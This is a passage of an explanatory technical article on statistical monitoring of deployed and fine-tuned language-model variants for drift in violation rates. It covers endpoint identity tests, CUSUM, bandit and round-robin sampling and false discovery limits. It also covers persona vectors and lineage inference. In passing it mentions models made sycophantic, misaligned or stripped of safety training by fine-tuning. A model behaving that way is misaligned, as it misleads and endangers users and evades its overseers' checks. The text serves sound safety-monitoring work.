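Exact ties are common in practice because of rounding and small variations in the computation, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, B3IT sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs, and later tests the service by collecting three new answers to each. On a benchmark of nine models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.90 (0.5 would be chance) at a cost of $2.20 a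 year for hourly tests. The next-best method that uses only tokens, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67, about thirty times as much.

The researchers also searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found border inputs on up to 78% of the endpoints. In a smaller monitoring trial, they tested 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

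Log probability tracking ran for longer, testing 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The B3IT trial's eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change. Both rates are in calendar time, which is rare in this field, but neither is a drift rate because nobody measured whether the changed models broke any norm more often. The log probability study compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples, so it could detect a sudden replacement but might miss a change spread over weeks.

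### What to do after an identity alarm

A model can change without getting worse. For one endpoint in the log probability study, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A sensitive identity test might well have detected Nikkumbh and colleagues' random weight updates, described earlier, even though those updates left unsafe answers in Korean almost unchanged. An identity test may also flag a change when a provider has fixed a fault.

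The identity test, which uses few prompts, is most useful for deciding when to run a longer behavioural test. Suppose the behavioural test takes 2,000 prompts. Running it every week would use 104,000 prompts a year, while running it only after an identity alarm, at 0.86 alarms a year, would use about 1,700. This approach relies on the identity test catching the changes that matter, and it misses faults that appear without any change to the model, for example when users start asking about a new subject.

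*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable test, which sends the same prompts to the original and current models and scores each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then places imaginary bets that the two sets of scores differ. If the scores have the same distribution, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 5%. An operator who treats a 20-fold gain as the sign of a change can therefore check after every batch and still keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The operator can also set a tolerance so that small differences do not count.

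This method was tested on models whose safety training had been deliberately undone by fine-tuning. Even for the Llama checkpoints that had changed least, it detected the change in almost 80% of cases within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The test looks for any difference in the scores, so the operator still has to check whether toxicity went up or down.

An identity alarm also gives an approximate date for the change, so the behavioural test needs less evidence. A test that starts at a known date with a 5% risk of error has a threshold of ln(20), or 3.0, instead of 11.5. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% then takes about 230 graded outputs instead of 875. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback system and suspension of the affected feature.

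### When the baseline is unknown

The CUSUM calculation assumes that the normal violation rate is exactly 1%. An estimate of that rate from 1,000 graded outputs has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an operator could easily measure 1% when the true rate is 1.5%. With the threshold of 6.5, there would then be a false alarm about every 6,000 outputs instead of every 100,000. If the true normal rate were above 1.8%, the sum would rise steadily and raise an alarm even though nothing had changed.

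*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known baseline with a calibration set, a sample of data from before monitoring began. After each new observation, the method estimates how the data may have changed and chooses a score that should be high if the estimate is right. It then bets that the next observation will score higher than the calibration set does on average. Because the method can revise its estimate as data arrive, it detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed score on three real data streams, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes.

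Zhou and colleagues prove that their method controls the average run length when the calibration set is large, and in their experiments 30 samples were enough. Thirty would be far too few to estimate the violation rate in the running example, since 30 outputs from a normal variant contain no violations 74% of the time. Their method is better suited to features that vary in every output, such as subject or style.

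### When outputs depend on each other

Outputs from a deployed model are rarely independent. As Xie points out, users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and each answer in a conversation depends on what came before it. If a model gives bad advice once, it may well repeat it later in the same conversation.

Suppose violations always come in groups of three, while the overall rate is still 1%. Each group adds 3.3 to the sum, so two groups close together are enough to pass a threshold of 6.5. False alarms would come about every 3,000 outputs instead of every 100,000. Grading only one output per conversation would remove this kind of dependence. Alternatively, the operator can set the threshold by simulating CUSUM on real conversations from when the variant was behaving normally.

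### When the grader errs or changes

Grader errors slow detection even when their rate is constant. If a grader wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a hundred, the operator has to distinguish a measured rate of about 4% from one of about 2%, and the first-order delay rises from 875 outputs to about 1,470. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured a larger slowdown in detecting when a model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, and they missed more than two thirds of cases. Much of the gap arose because the learned score captured less than a quarter of the available evidence.

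More accurate grades shorten the delay but cost more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a language model. This combination shortened the average time to an alarm in a question-answering experiment.

A grader that changes during monitoring is harder to deal with, because scores can fall even though the variant hasn't changed. This can happen when the grader is a commercial model that its provider updates. Li addresses the problem with anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current grader regularly rescores some of them, and since the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader.

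In the main configuration, Li used 200 anchors and had the grader rescore one for every five new outputs. When a stricter scoring prompt made the grader harsher, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. If the anchors don't provide evidence quickly enough, the main monitor raises its alarm first and the change is attributed to the product. In a test with a larger simulated shift, 50 anchors, and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

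## How to monitor many variants on a limited budget

The operator in the running example can grade 10,000 outputs a day from 1,000 variants, and the time to detection depends heavily on which variants those outputs come from. Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm every ten days across all variants, or one per 100,000 graded outputs. CUSUM then needs about 875 graded outputs from a variant to detect that its violation rate has jumped from 1% to 3%. The alarm threshold stays the same however the operator divides the outputs among variants, because each graded output adds at most the same amount to the expected number of false alarms.

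Each delay below is a first-order estimate, equal to the threshold divided by the average evidence per output. This calculation leaves out most chance variation, so the estimates are better for comparing designs than for planning a schedule.

### Equal testing and pooling

If the operator tests every variant equally, each one contributes ten outputs a day. One false alarm every ten days across 1,000 variants means one every 10,000 days for each variant, which is again one per 100,000 outputs. Detecting a drifted variant therefore takes about 88 days (875 outputs at ten a day). If it answers 5,000 requests a day, it will have produced about 8,800 extra violations by then. When several variants have drifted, one of them will reach the threshold sooner by chance. With ten, the first alarm might come after about 40 days.

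The operator could instead treat all the outputs as one stream. If every variant has drifted, 875 outputs are still enough, and at 10,000 a day they take about two hours. But if only ten variants have drifted, the overall rate rises from 1% to just 1.02%. The evidence per output is then about

0.0002² / (2 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.000002,

and reaching the threshold takes 11.5/0.000002, or about 5.7 million outputs. That is 570 days.

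Pooling outputs from all 1,000 variants detects drift faster than testing each variant separately only if more than about 25 have drifted. Evidence of drift in the pooled outputs grows with the square of the share of variants that have drifted, so doubling that share cuts the detection time to a quarter. Pooling takes about 144 days to detect drift if 20 variants have drifted, and 156 years if only one has. It also requires a very accurate estimate of the normal rate. To get the standard error down to 0.01 percentage points, the operator would have to grade about a million outputs, which takes 99 days.

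Pooling data across variants works well for detecting drift whose cause affects them all at once, such as an edit to a shared system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

### Adding up only the strong scores

The operator can also keep a separate CUSUM score for each variant and combine the scores into one alarm for the population. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2015) discusses two simple ways to do this. An alarm based on the largest score works well when very few variants have changed. Summing the scores works well when many have changed, but if few have, the sum is mostly noise from the unchanged variants.

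One solution is to reduce or ignore weak scores before adding them up. Hard thresholding ignores any score below a limit b. Soft thresholding subtracts b from every score and ignores negative results. Order thresholding adds only the r largest scores.

Counting the variants with many violations can reveal drift that is hard to see in the total number of violations. After 20 days of equal testing, an operator with 1,000 variants has 200 outputs from each. If ten variants have drifted, the expected total rises from 2,000 violations to 2,040, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of about 44. If no variants have drifted, about one will reach eight violations by chance. With ten drifted variants, the expected number with at least eight violations rises to about 3.5, an increase of about 2.5 standard deviations.

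Chan (2015), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, works out the shortest possible delay for a population-wide alarm when all N streams supply one observation at each step. The answer depends on how many streams have changed:

- If fewer have changed than roughly the natural logarithm of the average run length, the delay is inversely proportional to their number.
- If more have changed, the main difficulty is distinguishing them from the noise of the others, and the delay grows with the logarithm of N.
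- If more have changed than about the square root of N times the logarithm of the run length, a single observation from each stream is enough.

Chan also gives a rule that achieves the shortest delay in all three cases as N grows. It standardises each stream's recent total to a score z, so that z is usually between −2 and 2 if nothing has changed. It then sets negative scores to zero and adds up

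g(z) = ln[1 + p₀(0.83e^(z²/4) − 1)],

where p₀ is about 1/√N. For 1,000 streams, p₀ is about 0.03. A stream with a z of 1 adds 0.002 to the sum, one with a z of 2 adds 0.04, and one with a z of 5 adds 2.7. Hundreds of unremarkable streams therefore contribute less than one suspicious stream.

The table gives average delays, in steps, from Chan's simulations of 10,000 streams. The mean of each affected stream rises by one standard deviation, and the average run length is about 5,000 steps.

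| Alarm based on | 1 stream changed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 32.7 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Sum of CUSUM scores | 246.5 | 46.7 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of g(z) | 37.7 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The g(z) rule detects a change slightly more slowly than using the largest score when one stream has changed, and at least as fast as both alternatives otherwise. Its delays would be much longer for rare violations than in the simulation, because one simulated observation provides about as much evidence as 38 graded outputs in the running example. At ten graded outputs a day, each observation corresponds to roughly four days.

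### Following up suspicious variants

All the designs so far use most of the budget on variants that show no sign of trouble. Suppose the operator instead uses half the budget on the 20 variants with the highest scores. Each then contributes 250 outputs a day, and once a drifted variant is among them, detecting it takes 875/250, or 3.5 days.

The operator also has to wait for the drifted variant to reach the top 20. The other 980 variants share 5,000 outputs a day, about five each. A drifted variant has one violation per 33 outputs on average, so its first violation appears after about 6.5 days and raises its score. The operator can probably follow up most violations promptly. The 980 variants produce about 50 a day, and half the budget can clear about 42 suspects a day, because a normal variant needs about 120 more outputs, on average, for its score to fall back to zero after a violation.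 About one time in three, a drifted variant will look normal during the follow-up and the operator will drop it, which lengthens the average wait to about ten days. The total delay is therefore about two weeks, compared with 88 days for equal testing.

Round-robin CUSUM takes this idea to its limit by testing one variant at a time. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, analyse a general version that can also sample several streams at once. For single variants, it works as follows:

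1. Put the variants in any order, set the score to zero and grade one output from the first variant.
2. Add the evidence from that output to the score, which is +1.10 for a violation and −0.02 for a clean output.
3. If the score is zero or less, reset it to zero and move to the next variant, returning to the first after the last.
4. If the score is positive but below 11.5, grade another output from the same variant and return to step 2.
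5. If the score reaches 11.5, raise an alarm about that variant.

Most visits end after one clean output. If the 73rd variant breaks the norm, its score becomes 1.10 and the operator stays with it. After 54 clean outputs in a row, the score returns to zero and the operator moves on to the 74th variant. If the 73rd breaks the norm again after 20 clean outputs, its score rises to about 1.8 and the visit continues.

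A visit to a normal variant takes 2.2 outputs on average, so a complete round takes about 2,200 outputs, or a little over five hours. A visit to a drifted variant starts with a violation 3% of the time, and two thirds of those visits lead to an alarm, so each visit has a 2% chance of catching the drift. If only one variant has drifted, the operator needs about 50 rounds to catch it, which takes 110,000 outputs and 11 days, plus about two hours to confirm the change. If ten have drifted, the first correct alarm comes after little more than a day.

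Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this rule is asymptotically optimal if all affected streams change by the same amount. As false alarms become extremely rare, the search takes a negligible share of the total delay. In the example, however, the search takes 110,000 outputs and the confirmation 875, so we can conclude little from the theorem about a population this large. Their bound for finite thresholds includes a search term that grows with the number of unaffected streams, so, as they point out, a shorter list of candidates may speed up detection.

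The rule also has practical drawbacks. The operator has to grade each output before choosing the next, and switch between variants thousands of times a day. Switching is fast for LoRA adapters that share a base model, but slow if each variant requires loading a full set of weights. The operator will also tend to keep sampling a variant whose normal rate is 2% instead of 1% until it causes a false alarm.

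After an alarm, the operator can remove the variant and resume the rotation. If 20 variants have drifted, finding the first takes about 15 hours. The search slows as fewer drifted variants remain, and finding all 20 takes about 41 days.

### Rules borrowed from bandit problems

An operator choosing which variant to test faces the same trade-off as a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that looks best earns money now, but trying the others may reveal a better one. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem.

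Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, prove a lower limit on the delay of any such rule. The limit depends on the most informative test available, which is the test someone would keep repeating if they already knew what had changed. Their rule chooses a test at random with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise chooses the test best suited to the currently suspected change. They prove that when false alarms are very rare, its delay is at most 8/(1−ε) times the first-order limit, or about 8.9 times if ε is 0.1.

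A fixed ε wastes the same share of tests forever. Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, avoid this with a rule called Decaying-ε-FOCuS, which explores less as evidence accumulates. It doesn't need to know the size of the change in advance, because for each stream it finds the starting point and new mean that best explain the data. With M streams, it samples one at random with probability

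min(1, M/t^(1/3)),

where t is the number of steps since the most likely time of the change. Otherwise it samples the stream with the strongest evidence.

Kartzman and colleagues prove that the average run length with M streams is at least 1/M of the run length with one stream and the same threshold. In their simulations with up to ten streams, the run length hardly fell. They also show that the delay is at most the delay for one stream plus the time spent on the wrong streams. The main part of that extra time is at most 1.5(M−1) times the total delay raised to the power 2/3. Since the power is less than one, the extra time becomes a negligible share of the total as the delay grows, so the rule is approximately optimal in the long run.

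With 1,000 variants, the exploration probability stays at 1 until t exceeds 1,000³, or a billion outputs, which would take 274 years at 10,000 a day. Until then the rule samples at random, so it performs about as well as equal testing. The simulation results are consistent with this. With ten streams, the delay was 3.0 times the theoretical limit at a threshold of 1,000 and 1.7 times at a threshold of 10,000, but the operator in the running example needs a threshold of only 11.5. Kartzman and colleagues found that the delay grew in proportion to the number of streams at a realistic threshold.

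*Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (Zhang and Mei, 2020) uses a rule that performs better in simulation but has no proven limit on the delay. Each stream has a score R. When the operator tests a stream, its R becomes (R + 1) times the likelihood ratio of the new observation. Otherwise, R rises by 1, so a stream that nobody has tested for a while moves up the ranking. The rule can also add a random starting value that reflects how likely each stream is to change. The operator then tests the streams with the highest totals.

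Zhang and Mei simulated 100 streams of which they could observe ten at a time. When one stream changed, the rule took an average of 19 steps to detect it without prior information about which stream was more likely to change. The average fell to 12 steps when the starting values favoured ten streams that included the one that changed. An older rule, which adds a fixed bonus to the score of every unobserved stream, took between 36 and 63 steps, depending on the size of the bonus.

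An operator could base these starting values on each variant's training data. In the SafeTune experiments, for example, training on general instructions lowered refusal rates far more than training on maths, which would justify testing the general-purpose variants more often at first.

### A cheap first screen for served models

The operator can also use a cheap test to decide which variants' outputs to grade. Hourly log probability tracking, described in the previous section, would cost about $140 a year for all 1,000 variants. If the variants change as often as the commercial endpoints studied there, the operator will see about 2.4 changes a day. Grading up to 1,000 outputs after each change would use only a quarter of the daily grading budget.

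The operator can accept a 4% risk of error per follow-up test and still keep to one false alarm every ten days. Because the date of the change is roughly known, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 240 graded outputs. The total delay would be about a day, mostly because of the identity test. This method works only for services that return log probabilities, and it misses faults that were present when monitoring began.

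Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, spread unevenly across 29 of the 189 endpoints and seven of the ten providers in their study. One provider, Fireworks, accounted for nine of the changes but less than a tenth of the total observation time. Another, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. When one endpoint changes, it may therefore be worth testing others from the same provider.

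### Grouping variants by parent or training data

Variants that share a parent, a dataset or a provider can also share a fault. Suppose the 1,000 variants belong to 50 families of 20 siblings, and the operator pools the outputs within each family. Ten outputs a day per variant gives 200 a day per family. If all 20 siblings have inherited the same fault, the operator collects the 875 outputs needed to detect it in about 4.4 days, compared with 88 days when testing each variant separately.

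Grouping helps less when only some of the siblings have drifted. If half of them have, the family's rate is 2%, and detection takes 2,940 outputs, or 15 days. If only one has, the rate is 1.1% and detection takes about three years. The operator should therefore also keep the individual scores.

An operator can test the same graded outputs under several groupings at once. Grouping them by individual variant, parent, training dataset and fine-tuning method gives four sets of tests instead of one. To keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, each set must have a quarter of that rate. This raises the alarm threshold by ln 4, from 11.5 to 12.9, and the detection delay by about 12%, from 875 outputs to 980.

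Testing every possible group of streams would take much more computation. Halme and Koivunen explain that one can run a separate CUSUM for each group that might change together, with a higher threshold for groups that seem less likely to do so in advance. But K streams form 2^K possible groups, far too many to monitor when K is 1,000. Lineage records reduce the list to a few hundred plausible groups.

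Comparing alarms by parent model and by training dataset can also suggest a cause. If variants trained on the same dataset trigger alarms across several parents, the data is the likely source. The fault was probably inherited if the alarms are concentrated in one parent's variants across several datasets. Many uploaders don't declare a parent or describe their training data, which limits this comparison.

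### The designs compared

The first row of the table gives the estimated time to a correct alarm for any particular drifted variant, and the other rows give the estimated time to the first correct alarm. All designs use 10,000 graded outputs a day and the same false alarm limit.

| Design | 1 variant drifted | 10 drifted | All 1,000 drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | 88 days | 88 days | 88 days |
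| All outputs pooled | 156 years | 570 days | 2 hours |
| Pooled within families of 20 | 3 years | 15 days, if all are siblings | 4 days |
| Half the budget on 20 suspects | 13 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| Round-robin CUSUM | 11 days | 1 day | 2 hours |

Round-robin testing does best throughout, but it relies most on accurate baselines and immediate grading. An operator who can only grade in daily batches could get much of the same benefit by updating a list of suspect variants after each batch.

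These figures treat all variants as equally important, but people may use some far more than others. In the hypothetical example at the start, fifteen variants account for 99.2% of use, so the operator may want to minimise harm to users instead. The harm before an alarm is proportional to a variant's use multiplied by its detection delay, which is 875 divided by the number of its outputs tested each day. If all variants are equally likely to drift, the expected harm is lowest when each variant's share of the tests is proportional to the square root of its use. The fifteen popular variants then get 58% of the budget, or about 386 tested outputs a day each, and a fault in one of them takes 2.3 days to detect. The rest get about four a day each, and a fault in one of them takes roughly 200 days to detect.

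### Several alarms and false discoveries

The average run length limits how often false alarms occur, but it does not limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Over the 88 days that equal testing takes to detect a drifted variant, the operator can expect about nine false alarms. If 20 variants have drifted and the operator finds them all, about nine of 29 alarms are false, compared with about nine of ten if only one has drifted.

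Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no method with a finite average run length can always keep the false discovery rate below 100%. If nothing has changed and the operator stops at the first alarm, that alarm must be false, however late it comes. They therefore divide the false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time and call the result "error over patience". If this ratio is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected monitoring time.

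Their procedure ranks the K streams by evidence, finds the largest number r for which the r strongest streams each have evidence of at least K/(αr), and reports those r streams. Evidence here is the likelihood ratio itself, so a CUSUM score of 11.5 corresponds to about 100,000. The running example has ten rounds of 1,000 outputs a day, so one false alarm per ten days is one per 100 rounds, and α is 0.01. A single variant still needs evidence of 100,000 to be reported, but 20 variants reported together need only 5,000 each. This shortens the estimated delay from 88 days to 65.

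With α at 0.01, however, the limit on the false discovery rate after 65 days would be 650%, which is meaningless because the rate cannot exceed 100%. To guarantee that on average at most 10% of the variants in any report within 200 days are false alarms, the operator has to set α to 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005. Detection then takes about 128 days for a single drifted variant and 105 days for 20 reported together. Both times are longer than equal testing took with the looser limit.

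Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain why evidence from other variants cannot remove this cost. If two situations differ only in whether a particular variant has drifted, the other variants produce the same data in both, so only that variant's own outputs can distinguish them. A general alarm that some variant has drifted needs less data, because all the drifted variants provide evidence for it.

An operator may care more about the drifted variants that remain in service. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (2019) describes a method that limits the expected share of changed streams among those still in use, while keeping as many in use as possible. If 20 of 1,000 variants have drifted, reducing that share from 2% to 1% means withdrawing at least ten drifted variants, along with any normal ones that look suspicious. Under some assumptions about how the changes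 occur, the best choice for the next step is also the best for later steps. In general, though, no single method keeps the most streams in use at every later time.

### What shared ancestry breaks

Many of these results assume that streams are independent, that changes are abrupt, or that only one stream changes. The table lists the assumptions behind the main results.

| Result | Dependence between streams | Streams that change | Type of change |
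|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's shortest delay | None | Any share, by equal amounts | Abrupt and simultaneous |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues' round-robin delay | Allowed at any one time | Any number | Abrupt, from a known list |
| Kartzman and colleagues' delay | None | One | Abrupt, of unknown size |
| Zhang and Mei's rule | None | A few | Abrupt, of roughly known size |
| Dandapanthula and Ramdas's error limit | Allowed under a condition | Any number | At any time |

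Fine-tuned variants can violate all three assumptions. Siblings may drift together, a fault may get worse over several generations, and more than one stream may change. The last is usually the least serious problem, because a search has more changed streams to find.

Dependence between variants' results is a bigger problem for tests that add up violations across the whole population. Suppose all variants get the same prompts each day, and some days' prompts are harder. If this typically moves every variant's rate up or down by 0.1 points, the daily total of about 100 violations varies by 14 instead of 10. This doubles the variance, so the pooled test would take about 1,140 days instead of 570 to detect ten drifted variants. A change in the grader could have the same effect.

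Liu and colleagues suggest modelling the normal relations between streams and monitoring only the differences from that model. For example, the operator could subtract the day's average from each variant's violation rate. This removes the effect of hard prompts, but also hides any drift shared by all variants. Testing the unchanged base model on the same prompts gives a reference that does not drift with the variants.

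Shared ancestry also produces clusters of false alarms. Suppose 100 siblings inherited an acceptable violation rate of 1.5%, but the operator assumes the normal rate is 1%. At the more exact CUSUM threshold of 6.5, that error causes a false alarm about every 6,000 outputs, as in the previous section. Together the siblings supply 1,000 outputs a day, so they would cause a false alarm about every six days. The operator might mistake the cluster for evidence of a new shared fault. Comparing each variant with its parent's measured rate would avoid most of these alarms, but it would miss any fault inherited from the parent, so the operator also has to check the parent against the norm.

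## When to test, which internal signals to use, and who has access

Published weights do not change on their own, so an operator who grades outputs every day spends much of the budget retesting unchanged models. The alternative is to test each variant thoroughly when somebody creates or changes it.

Suppose the operator wants to tell a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%, wrongly flag only 1% of normal variants and catch 90% of drifted ones. The standard approximation for the number of graded outputs is

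n = (2.33√(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.28√(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 500,

where 2.33 and 1.28 are the numbers of standard deviations that cut off the top 1% and 10% of a bell curve. The real test is slightly worse, because violations come in whole numbers. An alarm at 11 or more violations in 500 outputs flags 1.3% of normal variants and catches 89% of drifted ones.

The daily budget of 10,000 outputs therefore covers 20 new variants. If publishers release 100 variants a month, as in an earlier example, the tests take about 1,700 outputs a day, a sixth of the budget. But Qwen gains 180 to 210 derivatives a day, and testing them all would take at least 90,000 outputs a day.

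Giving the same test to all 1,000 existing variants in turn takes 50 days. A variant that changes between tests then goes undetected for about a month on average, including cases where it passes one test and has to wait for the next. If the operator tests each variant as soon as it changes, the operator finds most such faults the same day. Testing in turn still detects changes sooner than equal testing with CUSUM, which takes an estimated 88 days. This is partly because testing in turn raises a false alarm every four days instead of every ten, and partly because the 88-day estimate uses a cautious threshold.

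If 2% of new variants have drifted, 1,000 tests will produce about 18 true alarms and 13 false ones. Grading another 500 outputs from each flagged variant would dismiss nearly all the false alarms, but it would also dismiss about two of the true ones.

### What a test at release misses

Testing at release catches faults in the weights that the test prompts can reveal. It misses problems caused by later changes around the model, such as Anthropic's serving faults. A customer-service variant that was harmless when it could only look up orders may do damage once its operator lets it issue refunds.

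Many of these changes also happen at a known time, so the operator can repeat the test after any edit to the standing instructions, sampling settings, tools or serving software. Companies that use a model through an API may not hear about such edits. They can instead repeat the test when the identity tests described earlier detect a change, though those tests will not detect a new tool.

What users ask for usually changes gradually, with no single event to trigger a test. If people slowly start asking a recipe assistant about fasting and diet pills, for example, no file changes, so no test runs. Scheduled tests would also miss the shift if they used the same prompts each time. The operator therefore has to grade a sample of real conversations continuously. Using 1,700 outputs a day to test new variants leaves 8,300 for this sampling, which makes the adaptive sampling designs described earlier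 about 20% slower.

### Warnings before anyone grades an output

Inspecting the training data before training starts can give the operator the earliest warning. Training on recipes or maths problems can weaken refusals too, so searching the data for harmful text is not enough. The operator needs an estimate of what the data will do to the model, such as the per-example risk scores that Wang and colleagues calculate from weight updates.

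In *Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic study, Chen, Arditi and colleagues make such estimates from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it, and recorded its average activations while it answered in each case. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for that trait. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a range of datasets, many of which contained deliberate mistakes or bad behaviour. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far training had moved the activations along the vector at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything.

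This shift correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, at 0.76 to 0.97 across the three traits studied (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so it is better for detecting a problem than for identifying which trait is involved.

Chen and colleagues could also predict changes in a model's traits before any fine-tuning, by comparing the answers in the training data with the original model's own answers to the same prompts. The further the training answers lay along a persona vector, the more strongly the fine-tuned model tended to show the corresponding trait.

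Even a correlation of 0.76 is well above the 0.57 that kept the mean violation rate steady in the earlier selection example. But correlations tend to be higher when outcomes vary widely, and these datasets ranged from harmless to deliberately bad. The same measurement might rank ordinary benign variants much less accurately, because they differ less.

An imperfect score can still help an operator choose which variants to test. Suppose 200 new variants arrive in a day and four of them have drifted. An operator who tests 20 at random will usually test none of the four. If the score ranks three of them among the 20 most suspicious, an operator who tests those 20 will probably catch two or three.

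### Later evidence on internal signals

A correlation doesn't show whether the shift in activations causes the bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's activations on its training prompts. They then added this average to the original model's activations while it read unrelated test prompts. The original model gave significantly more misaligned answers than it did with a random vector added. The shift can therefore produce misaligned behaviour without any change to the model's weights, at least at the strengths they tried.

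Another signal is the probability a model gives to prewritten answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses pairs of these answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measures how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This doesn't require generating or grading text. The table compares the average shift with the share of misaligned answers among 1,344 that each model wrote itself.

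| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Shift on 10 validation pairs | Pairs that shifted towards misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |
| Finance | 34.5% | 0.296 | 9 of 10 |
| Sports | 27.3% | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |

Ten pairs were enough to show that each model had moved in the wrong direction, but the size of the shift barely separated the worst model from the other two. All three had also been deliberately made misaligned, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would detect a rise from 1% to 3%.

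The amount of internal change is a poor guide by itself, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found with the refusal direction.

Knowing in advance which test prompts a dataset will affect would also help. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that behaviour spreads from training prompts to other prompts in proportion to how much their activations overlap in the model before fine-tuning. If that is right, an operator could choose the test prompts whose activations overlap most with those of a variant's training data, although this might miss a fault that appears somewhere unexpected.

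### Who can see what

These methods need different kinds of access, and few people have all of them.

| Party | Training data | Weights and activations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that fine-tunes and hosts models for customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its privacy rules |
| Hub that lists open weights | Only if the uploader publishes it | Yes | No, unless it also runs the model |
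| Deployer that runs open weights itself | Only if published | Yes | Its own users' |
| Deployer that uses an API | Only data it supplied | No | Its own users' |
| Outside user | Only if published | Only if published | Their own |

A provider that hosts its customers' fine-tunes can use every method described so far. It can screen the data before training, measure the shift in activations afterwards and grade real outputs once the variant is in use.

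A hub such as Hugging Face could compute activation shifts for every upload whose parent model it knows. It could also compare models fine-tuned from the same parent, which no single deployer can do. But once somebody downloads a model, the hub cannot see how they prompt it or what it answers. Deployers see the prompts, tools and complaints, but usually for only a few variants. If a deployer finds a fault and does not report it to the hub, other people may keep building on the same model.

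Outside users mostly have to grade answers or run identity tests, and only some services give them log probabilities.

### Finding the descendants of a faulty parent

When an operator finds a fault in a variant, the models that people have since built on it may well have the same fault. To trace them, the operator needs to know which model came first, because faults pass from a parent model to its descendants but not back. Model cards often omit the parent, and nobody verifies the ones that name it.

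*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses only log-likelihoods to infer each model's parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning on a task raises the likelihood a model gives to that task's examples, and models later fine-tuned from it mostly keep the increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on exactly one task. For each possible parent, the method takes the child's largest gain over that parent on a single task and subtracts the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger.

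For example, suppose somebody fine-tuned a base model on maths and then on translation to make model M. The table shows M's hypothetical gains over four candidate parents.

| Candidate parent of M | Maths | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maths model (true parent) | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| The base model | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| A sibling trained on maths, then summaries | 0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
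| M's own child, trained on summaries | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. With the training examples, the method identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. With new examples of the same tasks, it identified 56%. In the trees based on Llama-3.1-8B, that figure was only 23%, worse than the 33% from assuming every model descends directly from the base.

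These results also depend on favourable conditions. The method was given the base model and the full list of tasks, no generation was missing, and nobody had merged two models into one. Several of these conditions would usually not hold on a real hub.

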